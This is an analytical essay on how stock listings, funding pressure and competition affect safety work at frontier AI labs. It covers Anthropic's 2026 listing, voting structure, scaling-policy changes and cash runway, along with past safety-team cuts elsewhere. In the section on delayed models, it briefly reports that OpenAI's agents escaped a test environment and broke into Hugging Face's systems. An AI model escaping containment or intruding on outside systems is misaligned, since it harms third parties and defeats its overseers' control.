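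Investment was as responsive at listed companies whose share prices didn't react to their earnings reports as it was at private companies. The more strongly the share price reacted, the less responsive investment was. This pattern is harder to explain if managers of listed companies are merely lazy or overcautious, since such managers shouldn't care how earnings news affects the share price.

Most private companies, however, differ from a frontier lab in that their owners often run them and may plan to keep them for decades. OpenAI was private in 2026, but its investors were waiting for a listing and its shares already had a price that managers wanted to protect. A listing would therefore restrict such a company less than the comparison suggests. It would also bring in money, and work by Brown, Fazzari and Petersen suggests that share sales paid for much of the growth in research in the 1990s.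 A lab could therefore do more research after listing, but of a more conventional kind.

### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 with an unusual set of shares, described on the cover of its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public.

| Share class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public shareholders and other investors | One per share | Yes |
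| N | Mainly strategic partners | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of some directors | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The founders would win any general vote even if every other shareholder opposed them, but they can't choose most of the directors. The trust does that, and its trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company. This separates control from financial interest almost completely, since public shareholders bear the losses from a delayed product but have little say in whether to delay it.

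Class N shares generally become voting shares when a partner sells them to an unconnected buyer, so an investor such as Amazon can transfer votes that it can't use itself. Those votes matter little while the founders hold a majority.

The trust's power also has limits. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them, and that the trust will run the company only after enough founders have left. He thinks the trust looks more like a body for good general governance than for AI safety. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that one of the trust's board seats needs additional approval.

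An outside shareholder who thinks Anthropic is breaking the trust agreement will find it hard to sue. An investor or group must have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and must keep that share until the case ends. The count leaves out the founders' Class F share and any shares that trustees own. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, so the buyers in the offering together owned about 5% of the company. Their share of the votes was somewhat higher because Class N doesn't vote, but it would reach 10% only if nearly half the company's shares were non-voting. Some early investors might reach the threshold together. The trustees with votes, the company and the founders have their own rights to enforce the agreement.

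A stock market listing makes it easier for shareholders to challenge how Anthropic treats its public purpose. Delaware law lets holders of $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation sue over whether its directors balanced the required interests. But directors meet that duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest and make a decision that a reasonable person could approve. A court is therefore unlikely to object if the board moves some compute from safety to products. People who own no shares can't bring this kind of case.

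### Who can delay a release

Before each release, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tests the model for abilities that could help cyberattackers. The company then decides case by case whether to delay the model, restrict access or keep it from general use. A board committee helps oversee safety and security.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for dangerous capabilities, gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the final judgement on risk assessments. The board and the trust must both approve the risk report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its model adds little risk because rivals' systems already pose the same risk.

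This exception makes sense, since a lab that is falling behind will be especially tempted to make that argument. But Sharma asks who ensures that the company gets the approvals before it proceeds, and how the company would settle a disagreement between managers, the board and the trust. If managers decide how heavily their own case relies on the argument, they also largely decide whether anyone else has to approve it.

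In the procedure that Sharma describes, the trust cannot directly veto an ordinary release. It could elect new directors, who could replace the chief executive, but this would take time and might provoke the kind of staff revolt that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. OpenAI's safety committee has more direct power on paper, because it can stop a release itself. At Anthropic, whether a release goes ahead depends more on what the founders want.

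### Revenue from new models

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its caution could slow its gains. It also disclosed that models released in the previous six months earned more than 80% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or over $13.6 billion. Customers would have spent some of that money on older Claude models if the new ones had arrived later, so a delay would cost much less than the 80% figure suggests. If a delay cost half a month's revenue from the new models, the quarter's sales would fall by about $2.3 billion, or 13%, which analysts would notice.

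OpenAI's experience in the autumn shows that a new model doesn't guarantee more sales. Its revenue grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter, and GPT-6, released in September, was popular. But *OpenAI被困在增长里* (Yuan, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2, released in mid-November, attracted only 5.9% of spending through OpenAI's API, against 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage. OpenAI had expected annualised revenue to reach at least $70 billion by the end of the year, but it stayed flat. A lab that rushes out a weak model may gain little, which is a commercial reason to test more, but testing whether customers like a model is different from testing whether it is dangerous.

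OpenAI also plans to list in the first half of 2027, and *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes its flat sales as badly timed for that reason. A lab may face more pressure in the months before a listing than after it, because managers have one chance to set the price and can't raise the money if investors lose interest.

### Anthropic's third-quarter loss

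Anthropic didn't try very hard to look profitable before its listing. The figures below come from Rijo's report on the filing, with the first quarter calculated by subtraction.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | Loss of $1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | Profit of $1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | Loss of $567 million |

Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss primarily on $5.0 billion of compute rented under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme. Either could account for the whole loss, though the compute has received most of the attention. If long-term contracts had made the same compute 12% cheaper, Anthropic would have broken even. Without the donation charge, it would have made about $1.4 billion.

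Anthropic accepted a loss to get more compute just before asking the public for money, although it could have rented fewer chips or postponed the donation programme to show a profit. Its revenue has grown twelvefold in a year, and investors in a company growing that fast care more about growth than about a small loss, so they mostly press it to keep selling more. That pressure would favour customers over researchers when Anthropic divides the extra compute.

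Anthropic's much larger net loss is a poor measure of how the business is doing. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that the company had a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. Nearly all of it arose because Anthropic's rising value made its convertible notes, a type of debt that turns into shares, more expensive on paper. Mowshowitz puts the cash flow for those six months at a positive $3.9 billion.

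### How the shares have traded

Two days before trading began, Anthropic was offering 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, worth at most about $64 billion. It sold about $81 billion worth of shares at $83 each, so neither the founders' control nor the warnings about caution seem to have put many buyers off. On the first day, the price rose above $111 before settling at around $97 (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*).

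Anthropic's shares fell below $83 on 24 November, according to *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026). Forlini reports that by 4 December they were about 45% above that price, at roughly $120. Anthropic published no quarterly results between those dates, so the swing reflected changing opinions about its future. Nobody yet knows how the price reacts to earnings, which is what mattered in Asker and colleagues' research.

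Anthropic has little need to sell more shares soon, because it had large reserves even before the offering. A falling share price would affect it mainly through its staff's pay. A listing can also make employees rich, which Andrews gives as one reason inventors leave. Some of Anthropic's safety researchers may no longer need a salary, and could retire or do the same work at a non-profit that investors can't influence.

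### xAI, MiniMax and Z.ai

xAI reached the stock market as part of SpaceX, which listed in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.75 trillion. A rocket business and a satellite internet business share the accounts, so a bad quarter for xAI's models needn't ruin SpaceX's results. But analysts publish separate forecasts for its AI revenue, and the segment can raise that revenue by renting spare chips to rivals such as Anthropic. A listed parent has some reason to prefer this rent to research whose results might take years to appear.

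SpaceX's listing can't explain why xAI does so little safety work. xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024, and Olson's low count of its safety staff also predates the listing. Elon Musk and Anthropic's founders each have firm control of their companies, but SpaceX and Anthropic treat safety very differently.

MiniMax and Z.ai listed in Hong Kong at a much earlier stage. Z.ai had been spending more than ten times what it earned, so its shareholders were funding research and could hardly expect a profit in the next few quarters. With no earnings forecast to protect, a company like this has to show progress in some other way, perhaps with a new model or a higher benchmark score, which encourages capabilities research more than safety research.

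The two companies' later accounts could be a small test of Bernstein's findings, because their listing documents separated research compute from inference. A fall in research's share of compute wouldn't prove that investors caused it, since both companies were likely to gain customers anyway.

### Does founder control protect safety work?

The evidence from Bernstein and Terry suggests that managers cut unusual research partly because they fear for their jobs. Anthropic's founders can ignore a bad quarter more easily than most chief executives, which is the best argument that a listing will change Anthropic less than it changed the companies in those studies. But founder control also lets the founders pursue their own priorities. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as building AI that improves AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this. Founders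 who believe that have their own reason to put compute into capabilities research, even if no shareholder asks for it.

A listing also usefully gives a lab a strong motive to disclose bad news, because misleading investors can lead to lawsuits. On 2 November Anthropic added a warning that it might imminently meet its own definition of AI dramatically speeding up its progress, a trigger in its safety policy. Eight days later it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic might have announced this anyway, but the filing dated the announcement and exposed the company to legal risk if it was false.

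Disclosure can also make a company more guarded. The prospectus mentions catastrophic and existential risks to humanity, but Mowshowitz thinks that, to sound like a normal company, Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic has warned shareholders that caution could slow its growth, which lowers the risk that they will sue if it delays a model. But it has made no promise to investors about how much compute safety researchers will get, so it could cut their share without breaking its word or having to report the change.

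## What have AI labs cut or protected under pressure so far?

OpenAI once publicly promised a set amount of compute for safety researchers, a commitment Anthropic has never made to its investors. OpenAI's promise is the best-known case in a short record, drawn mostly from company announcements and from what current and former staff told journalists. The record starts with the technology downturn of 2022 and 2023, the closest the industry has come to a funding shock since chatbots became popular.

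### The 2022 and 2023 layoffs

Technology shares fell heavily in 2022 as interest rates rose. Meta's shares lost nearly two-thirds of their value, and its annual revenue fell for the first time. That September Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen engineers, ethicists and others who looked for possible harms in new products. It laid off 11,000 people in November and announced another 10,000 job cuts in March 2023. Later that year it split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to generative AI products, saying this would bring them closer to product development.

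Microsoft announced 10,000 job cuts in January 2023, a few days before it confirmed a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. The newsletter Platformer reported in March that the cuts had eliminated the company's ethics and society team, which helped designers apply Microsoft's AI principles to products. The team had about 30 members in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. Microsoft kept the office that writes its AI rules, and said in May 2023 that nearly 350 employees worked on responsible AI, a little over a third of them full-time.

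Neither company was short of money. Meta made a profit of $23 billion in 2022, but its shareholders wanted it to cut costs, and its shares nearly tripled in 2023 as it did. At Microsoft, competition seems to have mattered more. In a recording that Platformer obtained, an executive told the ethics team that senior managers were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly.

Twitter faced the most direct financial pressure. Elon Musk bought it in October 2022 with about $13 billion of debt, which cost the company more than $1 billion a year in interest. Within days, he dismissed about half the staff, including the team that studied bias in its algorithms. The company later told Australia's online safety regulator that it had cut its trust and safety engineers from 279 to 55, or by 80%. Musk said total staff had also fallen by about 80%, so the company seems to have cut safety engineers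 no more deeply than other staff. Musk's dislike of Twitter's moderation policies also contributed to the cuts.

Most of these teams worked on bias, privacy and harmful content in products. Long-term safety research did better at Google. The company cut 12,000 jobs in January 2023, but DeepMind's team for the safety of advanced AI grew by 39% that year and by another 37% by August 2024, according to its leaders, nearly doubling in size. The team was so small that cutting it would have saved Google almost nothing.

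Meta also cut exploratory research. In 2023 it dismissed about a dozen scientists who had built an AI model for predicting the shapes of proteins. The *Financial Times* linked the decision to the company's shift towards AI that could make money.

### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year later. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports, citing six people familiar with the work, that the team never received close to that share.

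The promise was vague. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether it meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. It also referred to compute that OpenAI had already secured, so the promised amount would not grow with the company. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and its total tripled every year. The team's share of the total would then have been:

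| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 1 unit a year, then 17 in the fourth | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

So OpenAI could have kept its promise on any of these readings and still given the team less than 1% of its compute by the fourth year. On the last reading, it hadn't yet broken the promise when it dissolved the team, although dissolving the team made it very unlikely that anyone would receive the rest of the compute.

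OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets. According to Kahn's sources, managers routinely turned down the team's requests. The team still published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

In November 2023, OpenAI had enough investors but too few chips to serve every customer, so it stopped accepting new ChatGPT subscribers for about a month. This looks like the sales boom in the 100-unit model.

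Internal conflict probably made the team's difficulty getting compute worse. Ilya Sutskever, who co-led the team, voted to dismiss Sam Altman in the 2023 board crisis and did not return to work after Altman was reinstated. Five of Kahn's sources said that getting compute became harder after that, and the team had lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the problems had existed from the start, and both accounts could be true.

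Jan Leike, the other co-leader, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman responded by describing a different approach, with more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. This may be a better way to make AI safe, as they argued, but it also shifts effort from long-term to product-facing work.

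### Shorter tests and looser rules in 2025

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models for dangerous abilities, compared with months for GPT-4 two years earlier. People familiar with the tests blamed competition, while OpenAI said it had automated much of the testing. Automation could explain much of the change, but some dangerous abilities only show up after testers have worked with a model for weeks.

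That same month OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its rules for models with dangerous abilities. The company may now relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. In February, Google had removed a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms, citing a global contest for leadership in AI. The change also made it easier for Google to sell to defence agencies, so money is a plausible second reason.

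### OpenAI's "code red"

In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" over ChatGPT after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models on independent tests. Ten current and former employees described the effect on research in *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, a *Financial Times* article reprinted in The Irish Times. OpenAI moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Researchers working on other subjects were often refused compute or got too little to test their ideas. Staff who worked on the image and video generators DALL-E and Sora also felt neglected.

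Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who had led work on AI reasoning, left in January 2026. He wanted to study how a model could keep learning without forgetting what it already knew. People close to him said that managers refused him staff and compute, but others said that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought the existing kind of model was more promising than Tworek's approach. The lab might have funded both approaches if it had unlimited chips.

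OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, replied that foundational research still received most of the company's compute and included hundreds of projects that researchers had started themselves. His reply is compatible with the complaints, because nearly all of that research compute could have gone to language models.

One of the people who left, Andrea Vallone, led safety research on how ChatGPT should treat users who became emotionally attached to it. She moved to Anthropic in January. Two people told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission. Protecting current users is part of product work, but it can conflict with the product's success if attached users are also loyal ones.

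OpenAI continued to cut projects in the spring. Tangermann reports in *Panicked OpenAI Execs Cutting Projects as Walls Close In* that Fidji Simo, who ran its products, told staff to avoid "side quests" and concentrate on coding tools and business customers. In March the company announced that it would close the Sora video app. It also gave up a partnership with Disney, which had planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, and later dropped the Atlas web browser. Altman admitted in August that OpenAI had fallen behind in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, eWeek reported.

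These cuts came within weeks of OpenAI's $110 billion funding announcement, so the company hadn't run out of willing investors. Tangermann still attributes the cuts to investors who doubted they would ever earn a return. The two explanations overlap, because a lab that spends far more than it earns has to persuade investors that it can beat its rivals. Chips were also scarce, and a video app uses many of them.

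OpenAI reorganised its safety work during the same months. In February it dissolved its Mission Alignment team, six or seven people who explained the company's purpose to staff and the public, and called the change routine. It also hired a new head of preparedness from Anthropic. *The Information* reported in March that Altman had stopped overseeing the safety and security teams to concentrate on raising capital and building data centres. Chen took over safety and Brockman took over security. Chen can give safety researchers chips more easily than a separate department head could, but he is also responsible for making OpenAI's models better. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests that a manager with both jobs will favour the one whose results are easier to measure.

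### What Anthropic changed in its safety policy

Anthropic published a rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. Many people had understood the old policy as a promise to stop training and releasing stronger models if the company couldn't make them safe enough. CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026) described the change as a response to competition. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the details are more complicated.

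| Subject | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping work on a model | Anthropic would stop if safeguards weren't ready, but could lower its requirements if a rival was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic will delay only if it clearly leads, or if every rival with a comparable model has strong safety measures and it hasn't matched them |
| Safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
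| Security against theft of models by governments' hackers | Required for some future models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| Case that risks are acceptable once AI can do a junior researcher's job | Required | No longer required at that level, but Anthropic will publish a risk report every three to six months |

Anthropic therefore kept its existing protections but gave up promises about future ones. The promise to stop had never been absolute because of the old exception. Williams and Freund say Anthropic gave the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct that impression.

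Anthropic (2026) said it changed the promise because tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had passed a danger threshold, Washington had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if careful labs paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", so the company changed the promise before the problem had occurred.

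*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) is by Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, works at the company and is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei. He says he had pushed for the change for about a year because the old rules created bad incentives. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well pass the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to meet the security requirements by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much. A lab in that position has a reason to conclude that its model hasn't passed the threshold. Removing the requirement makes an honest assessment easier, but it also removes the need to pause or slow down.

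Competition best explains the change, although a pause would also have cost Anthropic a great deal of revenue. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it made no sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Investors don't appear to have forced the change, since Anthropic had just raised money from them. The Pentagon issued its ultimatum on the day of the announcement, but Karnofsky's year of preparation suggests that the two were separate.

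Anthropic had loosened its rules at awkward times before. In 2024 it finished one round of tests three days late, then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying that this would avoid rushed work. In May 2025 it narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered threats from any sophisticated insiders, the same month that it began applying the standard to a new model. Each change had a technical justification, but rules that a company can rewrite when they start to constrain it are a weak defence against pressure from any source.

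Some later changes went the other way. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers, according to the company's version history (Anthropic, 2026). Williams and Freund also wanted the company to commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. Anthropic did not include this commitment, which would have protected safety budgets more directly than anything in the new policy.

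### Models that labs delayed or restricted

Anthropic first had a model of its powerful Mythos class in February 2026, but until June it gave access only to a small group of cyber defence partners because it wanted stronger safeguards against cyberattacks first. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei listed this among nine costly safety decisions in an October reply to a critic. He estimated that Anthropic had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead. He also said that rivals sometimes win customers by pointing to Anthropic's strict biological safeguards.

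Amodei chose the examples himself, and some of the decisions may have cost Anthropic less than they seem to. Demand for its compute already exceeded supply, so a general release of Mythos would have taken chips from other paying customers. Still, the company delayed its best product for four months in a year when new models brought in most of its revenue. This is strong evidence that commercial pressure doesn't always determine what a lab does.

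On 30 November, eleven days after its stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed a further slowdown. It had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Its shares were still well above their offer price a few days later, so the news doesn't seem to have alarmed investors.

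A short training delay does relatively little harm to a lab that is short of chips, because the lab can use some of them to serve customers in the meantime. A long pause in releases would do more harm, since customers would eventually move to better models elsewhere. Amodei's company also has a reason to slow down before its rivals do. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws that would make every leading lab slow down, and rivals can more easily dismiss such a proposal from a company that hasn't slowed down itself.

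OpenAI has delayed models too. It twice postponed a freely downloadable model in the summer of 2025, the second time for more safety tests. In 2026, its agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. eWeek reported that the company also froze or slowed other research and strengthened its monitoring. OpenAI was trying to catch up with Anthropic and preparing to list its shares at the time. But it was reacting to a public failure that had frightened the business customers it wanted, so the pause doesn't show that it would protect safety work outsiders couldn't see.

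Outsiders also gained more access. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who have much the same access as employees. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company's own testers completed a goal for finding weaknesses in its biological safeguards in October 2026, nearly three months early, though Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself.

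Critics say these steps are not enough. The day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined a coalition accusing Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while advertising its caution. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with costly stands and a relatively strong safety culture, but still considers that culture inadequate.

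### Money, competition or disagreement?

| Case | Best explanation | Did exploratory research lose out too? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2022 and 2023 | Money: shareholders wanted lower costs | Yes, the protein research |
| Microsoft, 2022 and 2023 | Competition to sell new AI products, during wider job cuts | Unclear |
| Twitter, 2022 | Money, from the debt, and the new owner's views | Unclear |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team | Chip shortage from growing demand, then internal disagreement | Unclear |
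| OpenAI's shorter tests, 2025 | Competition, with some help from automation | Not relevant |
| OpenAI's code red, 2025 and 2026 | Competition, reinforced by investors' expectations | Yes, more than safety did |
| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | Competition that it expected to face | Not relevant |

Competition explains the most cases, and none of the OpenAI or Anthropic cases happened when the company was having serious trouble raising money. OpenAI's slow funding round in late 2026 was the first real test under those conditions, and it is too recent for there to be a record of how the company responded. The cases are therefore better evidence of how labs behave when they are rich and short of chips than of how they would behave in a funding shock.

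Exploratory research clearly lost out in two of the seven cases, Meta and OpenAI, where the company moved resources to its main products and models. This differs a little from the 100-unit model, in which all capabilities research shrinks along with safety. During OpenAI's code red, mainstream capabilities research gained while unusual projects of every kind suffered. A safety researcher with an unconventional idea may therefore be in a position closer to Tworek's than to that of the people training the next ChatGPT.

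### How selective are reports of departures?

Journalists rely heavily on people who leave, and unhappy people have more reason to talk. The ten people who spoke to the *Financial Times* were at most 0.25% of OpenAI's roughly 4,000 staff. A company that size loses many people every year for ordinary reasons, and researchers who leave quietly for a better salary seldom make the news. Newspapers also don't report every request for compute that a manager approves.

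Fear can also keep criticism out of the press. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing jobs or shares. OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements that let it take back their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said in May 2024 that he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it and that the company would change it. Some critics probably kept quiet before then. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 may have made others cautious again.

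Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* in August 2024 that about 14 of the roughly 30 people working on the safety of very advanced AI at the company had left. He is a critic of OpenAI and was estimating, but normal turnover would not easily explain a loss of nearly half.

Departures from one lab don't always reduce the total amount of safety work. Leike and Vallone could both continue similar research because Anthropic, a rival lab, had the money to hire them.

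## What would a sudden loss of funding do to a lab?

No leading lab has yet been through a funding shock, but Anthropic's listing documents list its cash, its costs and the dates of its compute bills. We can use these to estimate how long it could last without new money and what it would probably cut first.

### How long Anthropic's money would last

If investors and lenders stopped giving Anthropic new money and its sales stopped growing, its reserves would cover the gap between revenue and commitments for nearly ten years, by the simplest test. That test spreads its $895.4 billion of commitments evenly over ten years, or about $90 billion a year. Revenue at the third-quarter rate is about $68 billion a year, which leaves a yearly gap of $22 billion. The reserves are about $212 billion, made up of cash and investments from mid-2026 plus $81 billion from the listing. If revenue fell by a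 third, they would last a little under five years.

That test undercounts the reserves. The banks running the listing used an option to sell extra shares, and seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom, bought more shares in a private sale. Anthropic received $91.6 billion from the public offering and $26.0 billion from the private sale, before fees (Anthropic, 2026). It already held $131.7 billion at the end of June, according to 金融界's *现金储备远超美国几乎所有公司* (2026), so the total is about $249 billion.

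The test also leaves out salaries and other running costs. Anthropic's adjusted operating income was $2.46 billion in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Subtracting that income and $9.86 billion of compute from the $16.96 billion of revenue leaves about $4.6 billion of other costs, or $18.5 billion a year. The adjusted measure excludes pay in shares and charitable donations, according to Deutscher's *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (2026).

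Finally, more of the money is due early than an even schedule would imply. By 10 November, Anthropic's compute commitments had reached $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 and a total of $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Payments would average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030 and about $30 billion a year from 2031 to 2045.

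| Assumptions | Revenue stays at $68 billion a year | Revenue falls by a third, to $45 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Even payments over ten years, $212 billion in reserve | 9.8 years | 4.8 years |
| Even payments, updated commitments, $249 billion in reserve | 11.2 years | 5.6 years |
| The same, plus $18.5 billion a year of other costs | 6.1 years | 3.9 years |
| The same, with the disclosed payment dates | About $7 billion left at the end of 2030, when the bills drop | 3.3 years, to about the start of 2030 |

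If revenue stays flat and payments fall due on the disclosed dates, Anthropic barely avoids running out of money. The table leaves out interest on the reserves, which would add about $25 billion at 4%. But Anthropic also expects to pay $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements with no fixed amount. Most of that is for capacity using TPUs, Google's AI chips, to be delivered between 2028 and 2031, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). If much of this spending came due before 2031, Anthropic would run out of money.

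Anthropic may never have to pay some of its fixed commitments. According to *Anthropic’s Record-Breaking IPO Comes With a $1 Trillion Financial Burden* (Duprey, 2026), about $186.2 billion of them depend on conditions or carry termination rights. If half of that sum were due before 2031 and Anthropic no longer had to pay it, the company could reach the end of 2030 even with a third less revenue.

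Flat sales would be a sharp break from the past. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew another 3.5 times by August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). Anthropic would need about $136 billion a year to cover its bills at their peak, only double its third-quarter rate. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, thinks it needs hundreds of billions, which is more realistic if the company keeps hiring and signing contracts.

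Sales could still stall quickly. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can leave with little or no notice, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). At the end of June, signed contracts guaranteed only about $10.8 billion of future revenue, or two months' sales at the third-quarter rate. Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario that it expects to beat about nine times out of ten.

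### The likely order of cuts

Anthropic's managers would start cutting spending long before the reserves ran out, partly because money that investors had already promised might not arrive. Google agreed in March to provide up to $20 billion on request, but Zinner reports that Google can defer some of this if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Google's share purchase at the listing may also have reduced that commitment by up to $10 billion. Amazon's offer of up to $15 billion comes in steps as compute capacity reaches agreed milestones, and a lab trying to shrink might not reach them.

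Meanwhile the largest bills would continue. Anthropic must spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft, $110 billion with Amazon and, according to Rijo, about $121.3 billion with Google, over terms that end between 2033 and 2036. It can end these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them, though it can cancel Microsoft capacity that never arrives. Cutting new orders would save little at first, because Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead.

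A lab could most easily drop short-term computing capacity. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX's AI business is worth up to $120.5 billion into 2029 and about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, far more than the $15 billion a year in earlier reports. Either company can end it on 90 days' notice once the initial periods finish in January and March 2027. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculates in *Anthropic, Amended* that Anthropic could exit by the end of May and expects it to drop this contract first.

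Dropping capacity makes sense if customers leave. If only investors leave and customers still want more than Anthropic can supply, dropping capacity would lose sales, and the company would do better to move chips from research to customers. In the third quarter, Anthropic earned about $1.72 of revenue per dollar of compute, including compute used for research. At that rate, it could close its first-year gap of about $21 billion by moving $12 billion of compute to customers, a little over a sixth of that year's compute bill. From late 2027, it would have to move about a third.

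These shares would be smaller if chips serving customers earn more than average, and larger if Anthropic had to cut prices to sell the extra capacity. In a general slump, the lab might find no buyers. Researchers would then keep the chips it had already paid for, as the opportunity-cost theory of recessions predicts.

### Would the staff leave?

Keeping staff would cost a lab much less than keeping chips. Anthropic's operating result and adjusted operating result for the third quarter differ by about $3 billion. Donations account for $2 billion of the difference, so share-based pay probably cost about $1 billion, or $4 billion a year. If the share price halved, replacing the lost pay with cash would cost about $2 billion a year.

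The harder problem would be keeping employees who already expect to receive shares. OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. If those awards lost most of their value, employees would give up much less by moving to a rival. Senior researchers would probably leave first, since they get the best offers.

Where departing staff went would depend on how widely the shock spread. A lab that got into trouble alone would lose people to other labs. If every independent lab were short of money, the main employers would be profitable companies such as Google and Microsoft, plus universities and non-profits that pay much less.

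Staff can move quickly, as they did at two smaller AI developers. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection AI's three founders and most of its roughly 70 staff, and reportedly paid the company $650 million. Three months later Amazon hired Adept's founders and much of its team. Adept said its original plan would have required it to concentrate on raising money. The wider industry still had funding in both cases, so other employers were keen to hire.

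### Who pays if a lab can't?

Labs need their suppliers to be able to borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines nearly $50 billion of debt used to finance a building plan that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Other companies borrowed the money, backed by long leases.

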